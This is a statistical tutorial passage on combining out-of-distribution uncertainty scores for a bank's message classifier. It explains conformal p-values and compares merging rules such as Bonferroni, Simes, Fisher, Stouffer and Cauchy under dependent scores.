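# Combining several uncertainty scores with conformal p-values and multiple testing

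## Scores, calibration data and the conformal p-value

A machine-learning classifier normally returns a label for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A classifier that may abstain can instead return no label and pass the input to a person or use a safe default. It usually decides whether to abstain based on a score that should be large when the model's answer is suspect. Researchers have proposed many such scores. Using several at once is useful because they fail on different inputs, but their different units make them awkward to combine. Conformal p-values put the scores on a common scale with a known statistical meaning. Multiple testing, the part of statistics concerned with drawing conclusions from several tests together, then provides rules for combining the p-values into one decision.

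### Three scores for a text classifier

A bank might use a neural network to sort customers' messages into twelve topics, such as lost cards, mortgages and disputed payments. Before assigning a topic, the network turns each message into a list of, say, 768 numbers, called the message's features. Some messages will be about products the bank launched after training the network. Others will be ambiguous, garbled or in the wrong language. Three scores might help detect all these messages.

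The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a message's features lie from the centre of a topic's training messages, relative to how much the features usually vary in that direction. The squared distance is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the message's features, μ is the topic's average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their topic averages. The score is the smallest squared distance over the twelve topics. When each topic's features follow a Gaussian distribution, a larger distance means a lower density, so the score serves as a measure of feature density.

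Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour needs no Gaussian assumption. The bank stores the features of its training messages and, for example, measures the distance from a new message to the tenth closest of them. A larger k guards against a single outlier in the training data making a strange input look familiar, which could happen with k = 1.

The third score uses the model's own confidence. The network's last step, the softmax, produces twelve positive numbers that sum to one, one for each topic. The score is one minus the largest of them, so it is high when no topic stands out. It takes the least computation of the three scores but has a well-known weakness. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, even on unrecognisable inputs.

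Adding up the three raw values would be close to meaningless. Under the Gaussian model, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a message to its own topic's centre averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39, while the softmax score never reaches 1. The sum would therefore be almost the same as the Mahalanobis score. Rescaling all three to the same mean and spread fixes the difference in units, but a plain sum is still an arbitrary way to combine them. Magesh and colleagues show this with two independent scores, each following a standard Gaussian distribution on good inputs. If bad inputs raise the first score by 1 on average and lower the second by 1, the sum has the same distribution on good and bad inputs, so a test that abstains on 5% of the good ones catches only 5% of the bad. The first score alone would catch 26%. If bad inputs raise both scores by 1, the sum catches 41%. There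 is no way to tell which case applies without knowing how bad inputs affect the scores.

### From score to p-value

The conformal approach discards the units altogether and keeps only ranks. The bank sets aside a calibration set, messages that played no part in training and that satisfy the null hypothesis, i.e., the claim that the model may answer. For a new message it asks how many calibration messages scored at least as high. With n calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ and a new score Sₙ₊₁, the conformal p-value is

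p = (1 + number of calibration scores with Sᵢ ≥ Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

Suppose the bank has 999 calibration messages and 11 of them have a Mahalanobis score at least as high as the new message's. Then p = (1 + 11) / (1 + 999) = 0.012. If the bank abstains whenever p is at most 0.05, it would decline to answer, but with a threshold of 0.01 it would answer. The p-value describes how rarely a fine message would look this odd, not the probability that this message is fine. Calculating that probability would require knowing how common bad messages are and how they score.

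The meaning of the p-value depends on exchangeability. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool, but so are some other sequences. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. These variables are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

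If the new message satisfies the null hypothesis and is exchangeable with the calibration messages, then p is at most t with probability at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. This follows from the new score's rank among all n + 1 scores. The numerator of p is that rank, counted from the top, because it counts the scores that are at least as large as the new one, including the new one itself. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes each of the n + 1 ranks equally likely. Let k be t(n + 1) rounded down. Then p is at most t exactly when the rank is at most k, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most t.

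The guarantee still holds when scores are tied. Define the count of a score as the number of the n + 1 scores in the pool, including itself, that are at least as large. If m scores have a count of k or less, the smallest of them has a count of at least m, so m cannot exceed k. By exchangeability, the new score is among those m with probability at most k/(n + 1), as before. Ties only make the test abstain less readily. This can matter for softmax scores, since rounding may make many confident outputs exactly equal. Breaking ties at random removes this extra caution.

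The proof depends on the two ones in the formula. Without them, a good message that scored higher than all 999 calibration messages, which happens once in a thousand times, would receive p = 0, and the bank would abstain on it even at a threshold of zero. With them, p can never fall below 1/(n + 1), so a bank with 99 calibration messages and a threshold of 0.005 would never abstain. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, cite about 1,000 calibration samples as a reasonable size for most purposes.

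The proof does not depend on the quality of the score or the model. Random numbers would give the same guarantee, though they would be useless as a score. The proof does require the bank to fix the score before using the calibration messages. If nearest-neighbour distances were computed from a store that included the calibration messages, each of those messages would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. The calibration scores would then be too small, and new messages would look stranger than they are. Drift in the messages between calibration and use also breaks exchangeability. Campos and colleagues consider exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications, particularly where a model generates text word by word.

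The method originates with *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, 1999). The score was the weight that a support vector machine, a type of classifier, attaches to each example, which is larger when the example is hard to fit. They ranked the weights from largest to smallest and divided the new example's rank by the total number of examples to get the p-value. They tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 400 training images. They observed that if even the best label for a new image leads to a low p-value, the image may not resemble the training data at all, as when a classifier trained on digits receives letters. Their version had no separate calibration set, so the machine had to be refitted for each new image and each candidate label. According to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), Papadopoulos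 and colleagues removed the need for this refitting in 2002 by holding out calibration data. The direction of the scores differs between papers, and some, including Vovk (2012), treat small values as the suspicious ones.

### The realised false-rejection rate

The guarantee just proved is marginal, meaning that it bounds the false-rejection rate (the probability of abstaining on an input that satisfies the null hypothesis) on average over the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. But the bank has drawn only one set and will use it for every message. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with many researchers who each have their own calibration set. The marginal guarantee holds for the group, but a researcher with an unlucky set may abstain too often on every later batch of data.

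The bank's realised false-rejection rate varies with the calibration set, and its exact distribution is known when the calibration inputs are independent and the scores have no ties. Let ℓ be t(n + 1) rounded down. The bank abstains when the new score exceeds the ℓ-th largest calibration score, so the realised rate is the share of all good messages that score above that value. For each calibration score, the share of good messages scoring above it is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The realised rate is the ℓ-th smallest of these n draws, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ.

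For 1,000 calibration messages and a threshold of 0.05, ℓ is 50 and the distribution is Beta(50, 951). Its mean is just under 5% and its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so 95% of calibration sets lead to a realised rate between roughly 3.7% and 6.4%. The rate is above the nominal 5% in slightly less than half of them. This variation is tolerable in most applications, but smaller sets produce more of it. With 100 calibration inputs and a threshold of 0.1, the realised rate exceeds 15% for about one set in eighteen. Low thresholds also increase the variation relative to the nominal rate, because the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nt). Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a test with a nominal rate of 1% may well have a true rate above 1.5%.

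Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the law on real images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they measured the realised rate at a threshold of 0.1 on the remaining 520,000 or so photographs. They then fitted a Beta distribution to the 53 rates, and its parameters were very close to the predicted ones.

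A calibration-conditional guarantee accounts for this variation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false-rejection rate for that set stays below a stated level. The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to lower the threshold. A general inequality in Vovk bounds the false-rejection rate by the nominal rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 turns 5% into 8.4%. This bound is loose, since the exact Beta law gives 5.9%. Under the exact law, a bank that wants a rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence should abstain when p is at most about 0.041.

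This fixes a single threshold in advance. Rules for merging several p-values often compare them with several thresholds, so Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to make the bound hold at all thresholds at once. The adjusted p-values are moderately larger. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, their adjustment based on the Simes inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

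### Two null hypotheses

The literature uses two precise meanings for "the model may answer". In most work on images, the null hypothesis is that the input is in-distribution, i.e., that it comes from the same source as the training data. The calibration set can then be any held-out sample from that source, and it needs no labels. The other null hypothesis is that the model answers this input correctly. To test it, the bank must label its held-out messages, run the network on them, and keep only those the network sorted into the right topic.

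The formula for p and the proof stay the same. If the labelled messages are independent draws from one source, the correctly sorted ones are independent draws from a narrower source, and a new message that the network will sort correctly comes from that narrower source too. Vovk has a general result of this kind, in which calibration examples fall into categories that may depend on the trained model, and the bound on the error rate holds within each category. The correctly sorted messages can be one such category.

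Many messages satisfy one of the two null hypotheses but not the other. "I never got the card you charged me for" is an ordinary message, but it might belong under lost cards or disputed payments, and the network may well get it wrong. If it does, abstaining is a false rejection under the in-distribution null and a correct one under the correctness null. The reverse could happen with a message about a lost card written in dialect, which is unlike the training data but may still be answered correctly. Magesh and colleagues argue that testing whether an input comes from the training source is really outlier detection, and that a definition of out-of-distribution inputs should also involve the model. Their definition compares the input and its true label with the joint distribution of inputs and model outputs. The true label is unknown when the model has to answer, however, and they conclude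 that a test should use internal quantities of the model, such as its features, as well as its final output. Their guarantee is still about in-distribution inputs.

Users mostly care about neither hypothesis as such. They want to know how often the answers they receive are wrong, which is the selective risk: the share of wrong answers among the inputs that the model does answer. A bound on the false-rejection rate does not bound it, even under the correctness null. Let w be the share of messages that the network would get wrong if it answered everything, r the false-rejection rate, and d the detection power, the probability of abstaining on a message that it would get wrong. Then

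selective risk = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

With r at 5% throughout, the selective risk can take very different values.

| Wrong answers without abstention (w) | Detection power (d) | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 21.9% |

In the third row abstention has made matters worse, because the bank withholds some correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The last row has the same test as the first, but on harder messages. Under the in-distribution null the gap is wider still. A test that caught every foreign message would leave untouched the errors that the network makes on ordinary ones, and if it errs on 10% of those, a selective risk of about 10% is compatible with a flawless detector. Bounding the selective risk takes labelled examples of wrong answers as well as right ones, in the proportions that will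 occur in use. (The share of good inputs among those that the model declines is a different quantity again, the false discovery rate, and it matters mainly for screening in batches.)

### Detection power and AUROC

Magesh and colleagues state that d, unlike r, cannot be guaranteed without prior information about the bad inputs. The bound on r implies only that the test accepts at least 95% of good messages. The bad messages could all fall in the region that the test accepts, and d would then be zero. A new savings product would come close to this if its customers wrote in the same vocabulary as mortgage customers, because their messages would have features near the centre of a familiar topic, plenty of near neighbours and high softmax confidence. The same problem arises under the correctness null when two customers send the same words but mean different things. The network is wrong about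 one of them, and no score computed from the words can separate the two.

Detection power can be calculated if we assume how the score behaves on bad inputs. For example, if a score is standard Gaussian on good inputs and has the same distribution shifted up by 2 on bad ones, a test with a false-rejection rate of 5% has a detection power of 64%. In practice nobody knows the shift, so researchers measure power on collections of bad inputs that they have chosen, and the result may not carry over to other collections.

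Many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Novello and colleagues describe the usual computation, which varies the threshold over all its values, plots detection power against the false-rejection rate, and takes the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly drawn bad input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly drawn good one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it requires no threshold, but it averages power over all false-rejection rates, including those too high to be acceptable. The Gaussian score with a shift of 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 but misses more than a third of the bad inputs at a 5% false-rejection rate. With a shift of 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the power at the same false-rejection rate is only 26%.

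AUROC and the conformal p-value both depend only on the order of the scores. Converting a single score into p-values therefore does not change its AUROC, except through ties, which arise because p can take only n + 1 values. Calibration gives the bank a threshold with a known false-rejection rate, but it does not make a Mahalanobis distance better at separating savings queries from mortgage queries. To separate them better, the bank needs a score that uses other information in the message.

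## Merging three p-values for one input

The message whose Mahalanobis score gave a p-value of 0.012 also has two other scores. Of the 999 calibration messages, 29 are at least as far from their tenth-nearest training message as this one is, and 199 have a softmax score at least as high. The bank therefore has p-values of 0.012 for density, 0.030 for distance and 0.200 for confidence. It wants a false-rejection rate of at most 5%.

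The bank cannot abstain whenever any one of the p-values is at most 0.05, because every extra score adds another chance of a false rejection. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, give the false-rejection rate for m independent scores as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. With α = 0.05, that is 14% for three scores and 43% for eleven. Abstaining only when all three p-values are at most 0.05 would avoid this increase, but the bank would then answer whenever a single score missed the problem.

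A merging rule turns the three p-values into one. For a good message, the merged p-value should, like the originals, be at most t with probability at most t. For this message, the standard rules return values from 0.002 to 0.161, so the bank would abstain under some rules and answer under others. The rules differ in what they assume about the dependence between scores and in how they weigh one very small p-value against several moderately small ones.

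### Bonferroni and Simes

The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of scores K:

p = K · min(p₁, …, p_K).

Here the merged p-value is 3 × 0.012 = 0.036, which is below 0.05, so the bank abstains. The merged value is at most 0.05 only if at least one of the three p-values is at most 0.05/3, and each of them is that small with probability at most 0.05/3. The probability that at least one of three events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the merged value is at most 0.05 with probability at most 0.05.

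This argument needs no assumption about dependence. If the scores are independent, the bound is nearly exact, with a false-rejection rate of 4.9%. If they are copies, the rate drops to 1.7%, and the bank loses detection power with no benefit. Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value, so it works best when one score is extreme, and a second small p-value does not lower the merged value. The bank could also split the 5% unequally, with half for density and a quarter for each of the others. The merged value would then be 0.012/0.5 = 0.024, and the same proof applies as long as the bank fixes the shares in advance.

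The Simes rule takes the other p-values into account. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest as p₍₁₎, …, p₍K₎, it is

p = min over k of (K/k) · p₍ₖ₎.

The candidates are 3 × 0.012 = 0.036, 1.5 × 0.030 = 0.045 and 1 × 0.200 = 0.200, so the result is again 0.036. The Simes p-value never exceeds the Bonferroni p-value, and it is smaller when the scores agree. For example, three p-values of 0.04 merge to 0.04 under Simes and 0.12 under Bonferroni. Li and colleagues reach the same decision by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, designed for sorting many hypotheses, to the p-values of a single image. They reject the image if the procedure rejects any hypothesis.

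When the p-values are independent and uniform, Simes with limit α abstains with probability exactly α. With two p-values, it abstains if either is at most α/2, which has probability α − α²/4, or if both lie between α/2 and α, which adds α²/4 for a total of α. Dependence can raise this probability. Suppose that each p-value falls below α/2 only when the other exceeds α, and that the two always fall between α/2 and α together. Each is still uniform, but the rule now abstains with probability α/2 + α/2 + α/2 = 1.5α. For K scores, dependence can multiply the probability by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, so with three scores a nominal 5% could be as high as 9.2%.

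Simes' method remains valid under certain kinds of positive dependence. The usual condition is positive regression dependence on a subset. Magesh and colleagues state that conformal p-values for several scores of one input do not meet this condition, because the shared input makes them highly dependent. High dependence alone does not rule it out, since three identical p-values are completely dependent and still meet the condition. But the bank has no proof that its own scores meet it.

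Hommel's correction of 1983 removes the problem by multiplying the Simes value by the worst factor. For three scores this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, and the merged p-value becomes 0.066, so the bank answers. To see why the correction works, let u = 0.05/5.5 ≈ 0.0091. A p-value gets one point if it is at most u, half a point between u and 2u, a third of a point between 2u and 3u, and none above 3u. The corrected rule abstains if one p-value is at most u, two are at most 2u or three are at most 3u, and in each case the points add up to at least 1. On a good message each p-value gets at most u(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.05/3 points on average, so the total averages at most 0.05, however the p-values depend on each other. The total is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1 with probability at most 0.05, which limits the chance of abstaining on a good message. The message in this example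 gets only half a point, for its density.

In *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020) noticed that the correction wastes some of these points. With four scores, one p-value worth a half and two worth a quarter also add up to 1, but Hommel's rule does not abstain. Their "grid harmonic" rule abstains whenever the points reach 1 and keeps the same guarantee. It improves on Hommel's rule only when there are four or more scores, so it would not help with this message.

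They also proved that no rule can return less than the Simes value if it treats all scores alike and is valid under any dependence. In the worked example, the sorted p-values are at least 0.012, 0.024 and 0.036, so a rule that increases with its inputs must return at least as much as it would for those three numbers. A source of good messages could have p-values of 0.012, 0.024 and 0.036 in random order with probability 0.036, and all equal to 1 otherwise. Each p-value would be valid on its own, since it would be at most 0.012 with probability 0.012, at most 0.024 with probability 0.024, and at most 0.036 with probability 0.036. A rule that ignores the order returns the same number whenever the three values appear, which happens with probability 0.036, so a valid rule must return at least 0.036, the Simes value.

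Bonferroni attains this bound for the bank's message, so any rule that treats the scores alike and returns less than 0.036 must rely on an assumption about how the scores depend on one another.

### Averages and e-values

Averaging seems the most natural way to combine p-values, but the plain average is not valid. Suppose the second of two p-values equals 0.05 minus the first whenever the first is below 0.05, and equals the first otherwise. Both are uniform, yet their average is exactly 0.025 in 5% of cases. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, recall an old result by Rüschendorf that doubling the average is always enough:

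p = (2/K) · (p₁ + … + p_K).

The two p-values just described show that a factor smaller than 2 would not work in general. For the bank's message, the average is 0.081 and twice the average is 0.161, so the bank answers. Under this rule, the bank cannot abstain at the 5% level if any of the three p-values exceeds 0.075, even if the other two are almost zero. The rule suits scores that all give similar, small p-values. It is very cautious when the scores are independent, with a false-rejection rate of about 0.007% instead of 5%.

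The proof uses e-values. In *Symmetric Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Efficient Uncertainty Sets*, Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb (2026) define an e-variable as a non-negative random quantity whose expectation under the null hypothesis is at most 1, and an e-value as its observed value. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20, by Markov's inequality. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they are dependent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. This makes e-values much simpler to merge than p-values.

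A calibrator converts a p-value into an e-value. It is a decreasing function whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. For a limit of 0.05, one calibrator is e = 40 − 800p when p is below 0.05 and e = 0 otherwise, which integrates to 1. If twice the average p-value is at most 0.05, then the average of 40 − 800p is at least 20, and replacing negative terms with zero can only raise it. The averaged e-value is therefore at least 20 whenever the rule abstains. It reaches 20 for at most 5% of good messages, so the rule abstains on at most 5% of them.

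The proof also shows that doubling the average is wasteful, because it in effect counts the confidence p-value of 0.200 as 40 − 160 = −120 when the proof would allow zero. Vovk and colleagues use this to construct a strictly better rule. At a limit of 0.05, the three e-values become 30.4, 16 and 0, and their average of 15.5 is still short of the required 20. The smallest limit at which the improved rule would abstain is 0.084, about half the original rule's 0.161.

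Vovk and colleagues prove that this construction is general. A merging rule is admissible if no other valid rule is at least as small everywhere and smaller somewhere. If an admissible rule treats the scores alike and scales with its inputs, so that halving all the p-values halves the result, then there is a calibrator f such that the rule rejects at a limit ε exactly when the average of f(p₁/ε), …, f(p_K/ε) is at least 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states more broadly that admissible merging under arbitrary dependence must use e-values. Because f is zero above 1, p-values larger than ε add nothing to the average, so a 5% test of this kind gives the same decision whether the confidence p-value is 0.200 or 0.900.

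However, the calibrator has to suit the limit. A general-purpose choice such as f(p) = 1/(2√p) turns the three p-values into e-values of 4.6, 2.9 and 1.1, which average 2.9. The merged p-value would be 1/2.9, or about 0.35. E-values can also be computed directly from the scores, without p-values. Alami and colleagues divide each score by the mean of all the scores, including the new one, and the resulting ratio has expectation 1 if the scores are positive and exchangeable. Comparing this ratio directly with a threshold of 20 works poorly for the squared Mahalanobis distance, which varies so little around its mean that only an extremely unusual message would score 20 times the mean. Alami and colleagues instead use the ratios to put scores from several models on one scale, then calibrate the combined value.

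Vovk and Wang cover a family of averages, ((p₁ʳ + … + p_Kʳ)/K)^(1/r), each with its own multiplier. As r decreases from 1, the smallest p-value gains influence. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) describes the familiar rules as members of this family, with Bonferroni at the extreme where only the smallest p-value counts. For the geometric mean (r = 0), a multiplier of e ≈ 2.72 is enough for any number of scores and gives 0.113 for the bank's message. The exact multiplier for three scores is 2.52, which gives 0.105. For the harmonic mean (r = −1), the multiplier for three scores is about 2.75, which gives 0.068. The improved versions by Vovk and colleagues lower the results to 0.069 for the geometric mean and 0.056 for the harmonic mean, both still above the limit.

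### Fisher's method and dependent scores

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together. Its usual statistic is

F = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K).

If a p-value is uniform, −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of these terms over K independent p-values then has 2K degrees of freedom, and the merged p-value is the probability that such a variable exceeds F. The bank's message has F = 19.1, far above the 5% threshold of 12.6 for 6 degrees of freedom, and its merged p-value is 0.004.

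That is a ninth of what Bonferroni gives, because Fisher's method treats the scores as independent evidence. For example, three p-values of 0.10 merge to 0.032. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022), in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*, cite a classical result that the method is asymptotically optimal for independent p-values, meaning that as the samples behind them grow, no other rule makes the merged p-value shrink at a faster exponential rate. But they consider pooling several large studies, whereas the bank has one message. They also note that Fisher's method can have poor power when only a few of the p-values carry a signal.

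The bank's scores are not separate pieces of evidence. All three come from the same message and the same network. If a good message happens to use unusual words, its features move away from the centre of its topic, which tends to raise both the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to its neighbours. The softmax is computed from those same features. Vovk and colleagues borrow a distinction from the statistician I. J. Good between tests in parallel, which use the same evidence, and tests in series, whose evidence one may judge to be independent. The three scores are tests in parallel. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, likewise observe that the p-values of several detectors on one sample are often correlated, and they add a correction for it. (The p-values of different messages also depend on each other if they share a calibration set, but this matters only for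 screening in batches.)

Dependence of this kind makes Fisher's method abstain too often. In the extreme case where all three p-values are identical, F = −6 ln p, which exceeds 12.59 whenever p is below e^(−12.59/6) = 0.123. A nominal 5% test would then reject about 12% of good messages. With eleven identical scores, the threshold is 33.92 on 22 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects whenever p is below e^(−33.92/22) = 0.214, or about 21% of the time. The rate rises because Fisher's method treats each copy of a score as independent evidence, although the copies add no information. Vovk and colleagues point out that when a rule assumes independence, a rejection may be evidence against that assumption rather than against the null hypothesis, and a single set of p-values is not enough to determine which.

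Morton Brown proposed a correction in 1975. Correlation does not change the mean of F, which is 2K for uniform p-values, but it does change the variance:

Var(F) = 4K + 2 Σ Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

Brown's method replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a scaled one with the right mean and variance. It divides F by c = Var(F)/(4K) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 8K²/Var(F) degrees of freedom. The bank can estimate the covariances from the p-values of good messages. If the logarithms of its p-values have a correlation of 0.5 for every pair, Var(F) is 24 instead of 12, c is 2, and the degrees of freedom fall from 6 to 3. The merged p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.023. By the same approximation, the uncorrected test would reject nearly 10% of good messages.

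Brown's correction is exact when the p-values are independent or identical. Between these extremes, it matches only the mean and variance of F, but the false-rejection rate depends on the tail of the distribution. Vovk and Wang class it among methods whose merged p-values are only approximate, so the bank could not cite it as a guarantee.

Fisher's statistic may rank inputs well even without a guarantee. Li and colleagues computed a p-value from the features at each layer of an image classifier and merged the p-values by several rules. One was Fisher's, with its usual threshold for independent p-values, although they expected the layers to be highly correlated. In their tests with nearest-neighbour distances on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Fisher's method did best overall. When the detector accepted about 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted 7.47% of foreign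 ones on average, compared with 24.09% with the last layer alone. Because this comparison fixes the acceptance rate of ordinary images, it supports the ranking but does not show that a nominal 5% threshold would reject 5% of them.

### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a standard Gaussian value, zₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pₖ), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. It adds these values and divides the sum by √K. For the bank's message, the values are 2.26, 1.88 and 0.84, so the statistic is 4.98/√3 = 2.87 and the merged p-value is 0.002, the smallest of all.

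Dividing by √K is correct only if the p-values are independent. With identical p-values, a nominal 5% test would reject 17% of good messages for three scores and 31% for eleven, so duplication harms Stouffer's method even more than Fisher's. Stouffer's method is easier to correct, however, because if the z-values are jointly Gaussian, the bank can divide their sum by its actual standard deviation and get an exact test. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, this correction would raise the merged p-value to 0.021. But converting the p-values to z-values only makes each zₖ Gaussian on its own, which doesn't guarantee that they are jointly Gaussian.

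Stouffer's method gives a low combined p-value when the individual p-values are all fairly low, but a high p-value can cancel a low one. In the earlier example from Magesh and colleagues with two independent Gaussian scores, adding the raw scores was Stouffer's method. Simes would catch 32% of bad inputs when both scores rise, compared with 41% for Stouffer's method, but 17% compared with 5% when one score rises and the other falls.

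### The Cauchy combination

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, looked for a rule that dependence would hardly affect. They wanted it for genetic studies, where correlated p-values are common and simulating their joint distribution takes too long. Their statistic is

T = Σ wₖ tan((0.5 − pₖ)π),

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Each tangent follows a standard Cauchy distribution when its p-value is uniform, and the merged p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. With equal weights, the bank's message has tangents of 26.5, 10.6 and 1.4. They average 12.8, so the merged p-value is 0.025 and the bank abstains.

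The rule uses the Cauchy distribution because the average of standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, whether the variables are independent or identical. The rule is therefore exact in both cases, while the false-rejection rate of Fisher's method rises from 5% in the first to 12% in the second. For correlations in between, Liu and Xie prove that the rule's false-rejection rate approaches the nominal rate as the nominal rate goes to zero. Correlation has little effect on the tail because a large sum of Cauchy variables usually comes from a single enormous term.

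Liu and Xie's theorem allows any correlations between the test statistics, provided each pair is jointly Gaussian, which is narrower than the "arbitrary dependency structures" in their paper's title. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, relax this condition and show that six popular models of dependence satisfy the weaker version. The rule still cannot be valid under every form of dependence, because its result of 0.025 is below the Simes value of 0.036. The artificial source of good messages described earlier is a counterexample. Its p-values of 0.012, 0.024 and 0.036 merge to just under 0.020 and appear with probability 0.036, so a test with a nominal rate of 2% would reject 3.6% of good messages. The bank would need to measure how closely the rule keeps to 5% on its own scores.

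For small p-values the tangent is close to 1/(πp), so the rule behaves much like a harmonic mean and favours one extreme score. A p-value close to 1 gives a large negative tangent, which can cancel strong evidence from other scores, and this weakness matters for neural networks. If the network were extremely sure of a wrong answer, so that the confidence p-value was 0.99 instead of 0.200, the merged value would rise from 0.025 to 0.165 and the bank would answer. A conformal p-value can equal 1 when the new score is lower than every calibration score. Both the Cauchy and the Stouffer statistics are then minus infinity, and the merged p-value is 1 whatever the other scores are.

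### One extreme score or several moderate ones

Two more messages show that the rules are more sensitive to different patterns of warnings. One message has a strong warning from density and none from the other two scores, and the other has mild warnings from all three.

| Rule | Dependence it tolerates | 0.012, 0.030, 0.200 | 0.012, 0.600, 0.700 | 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | any | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.300 |
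| Simes | none, or some positive kinds | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| Simes with correction | any | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.183 |
| Twice the average | any | 0.161 | 0.875 | 0.200 |
| Fisher | none | 0.004 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| Stouffer | none | 0.002 | 0.197 | 0.013 |
| Cauchy | many kinds, approximately | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.100 |

At a limit of 0.05, a system that merges with Bonferroni, Simes or Cauchy abstains on the message with one strong warning and answers the message with three mild warnings. With Fisher or Stouffer, it does the opposite. These two methods give the three mild warnings a small merged p-value only because they assume the scores are independent. If the scores are near-copies, three p-values of 0.10 are little more evidence than one, and a tenth of good messages get a p-value of 0.10 or lower.

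Vovk and Wang compared the averages and Bonferroni in simulations. They ran several tests on Gaussian samples and varied the tests' similarity by sharing or correlating observations. At a 5% level, Bonferroni had the most power when the tests were almost independent, and the arithmetic and geometric averages were better when the tests were highly similar. The geometric average did reasonably well in most settings. But every test in these simulations had the same true effect, whereas a bank combines scores because it expects some of them to miss a given problem. That favours rules that depend mostly on the smallest p-value. Long and colleagues prove that one such rule, the Cauchy rule, has at least as much power as a test based on the minimum p-value, but their proof applies when the number of p-values goes to infinity, under some regularity conditions, so it does not settle the choice for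 three scores.

### The resolution limit

Bonferroni multiplies the smallest possible conformal p-value, 1/(n + 1), by K. It can therefore abstain at a limit α only if K/(n + 1) is at most α, which means that

n ≥ K/α − 1.

Three scores at 5% need only 59 calibration inputs. Eleven scores at 1% need 1,099, and with even one fewer the bank would never abstain, however unusual the message. With exactly 1,099, it would abstain only if the message exceeded every calibration input on at least one score, so a single calibration message with a very high Mahalanobis distance would make that score practically useless. With 10,999 calibration inputs, the bank would still abstain if up to nine of them scored at least as high as the new message on one of the scores.

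Rules that take agreement between scores into account can require fewer calibration inputs. If two of the eleven scores exceed all their calibration scores, Simes needs 549 calibration inputs to abstain at the 1% level. Correcting for arbitrary dependence raises the requirement, to 3,321 when only one score exceeds all its calibration scores.

Fisher's method can return a merged p-value below 0.001, the minimum for a single score with 999 calibration messages, because it multiplies the p-values as if the scores were independent. When all three p-values are 0.001, it returns about 0.00000024, or one in four million. A sample of 999 messages can't show directly that an event is so rare. If the scores are copies of one another, the correct merged value is still 0.001.

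## Eleven scores in an image classifier: the test of Magesh and colleagues

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023) built these pieces into a complete detector for image classifiers in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, the journal version of their 2022 paper. The detector takes up to eleven scores from one network, turns them into conformal p-values and merges them. They also prove a theorem about the calibration set actually drawn. By their account, *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) had already combined statistics from the layers of convolutional networks, using rules based on Simes and Fisher. But that method bounded the false-rejection rate only on average over calibration sets, and it worked only for convolutional networks.

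### A definition that includes the model

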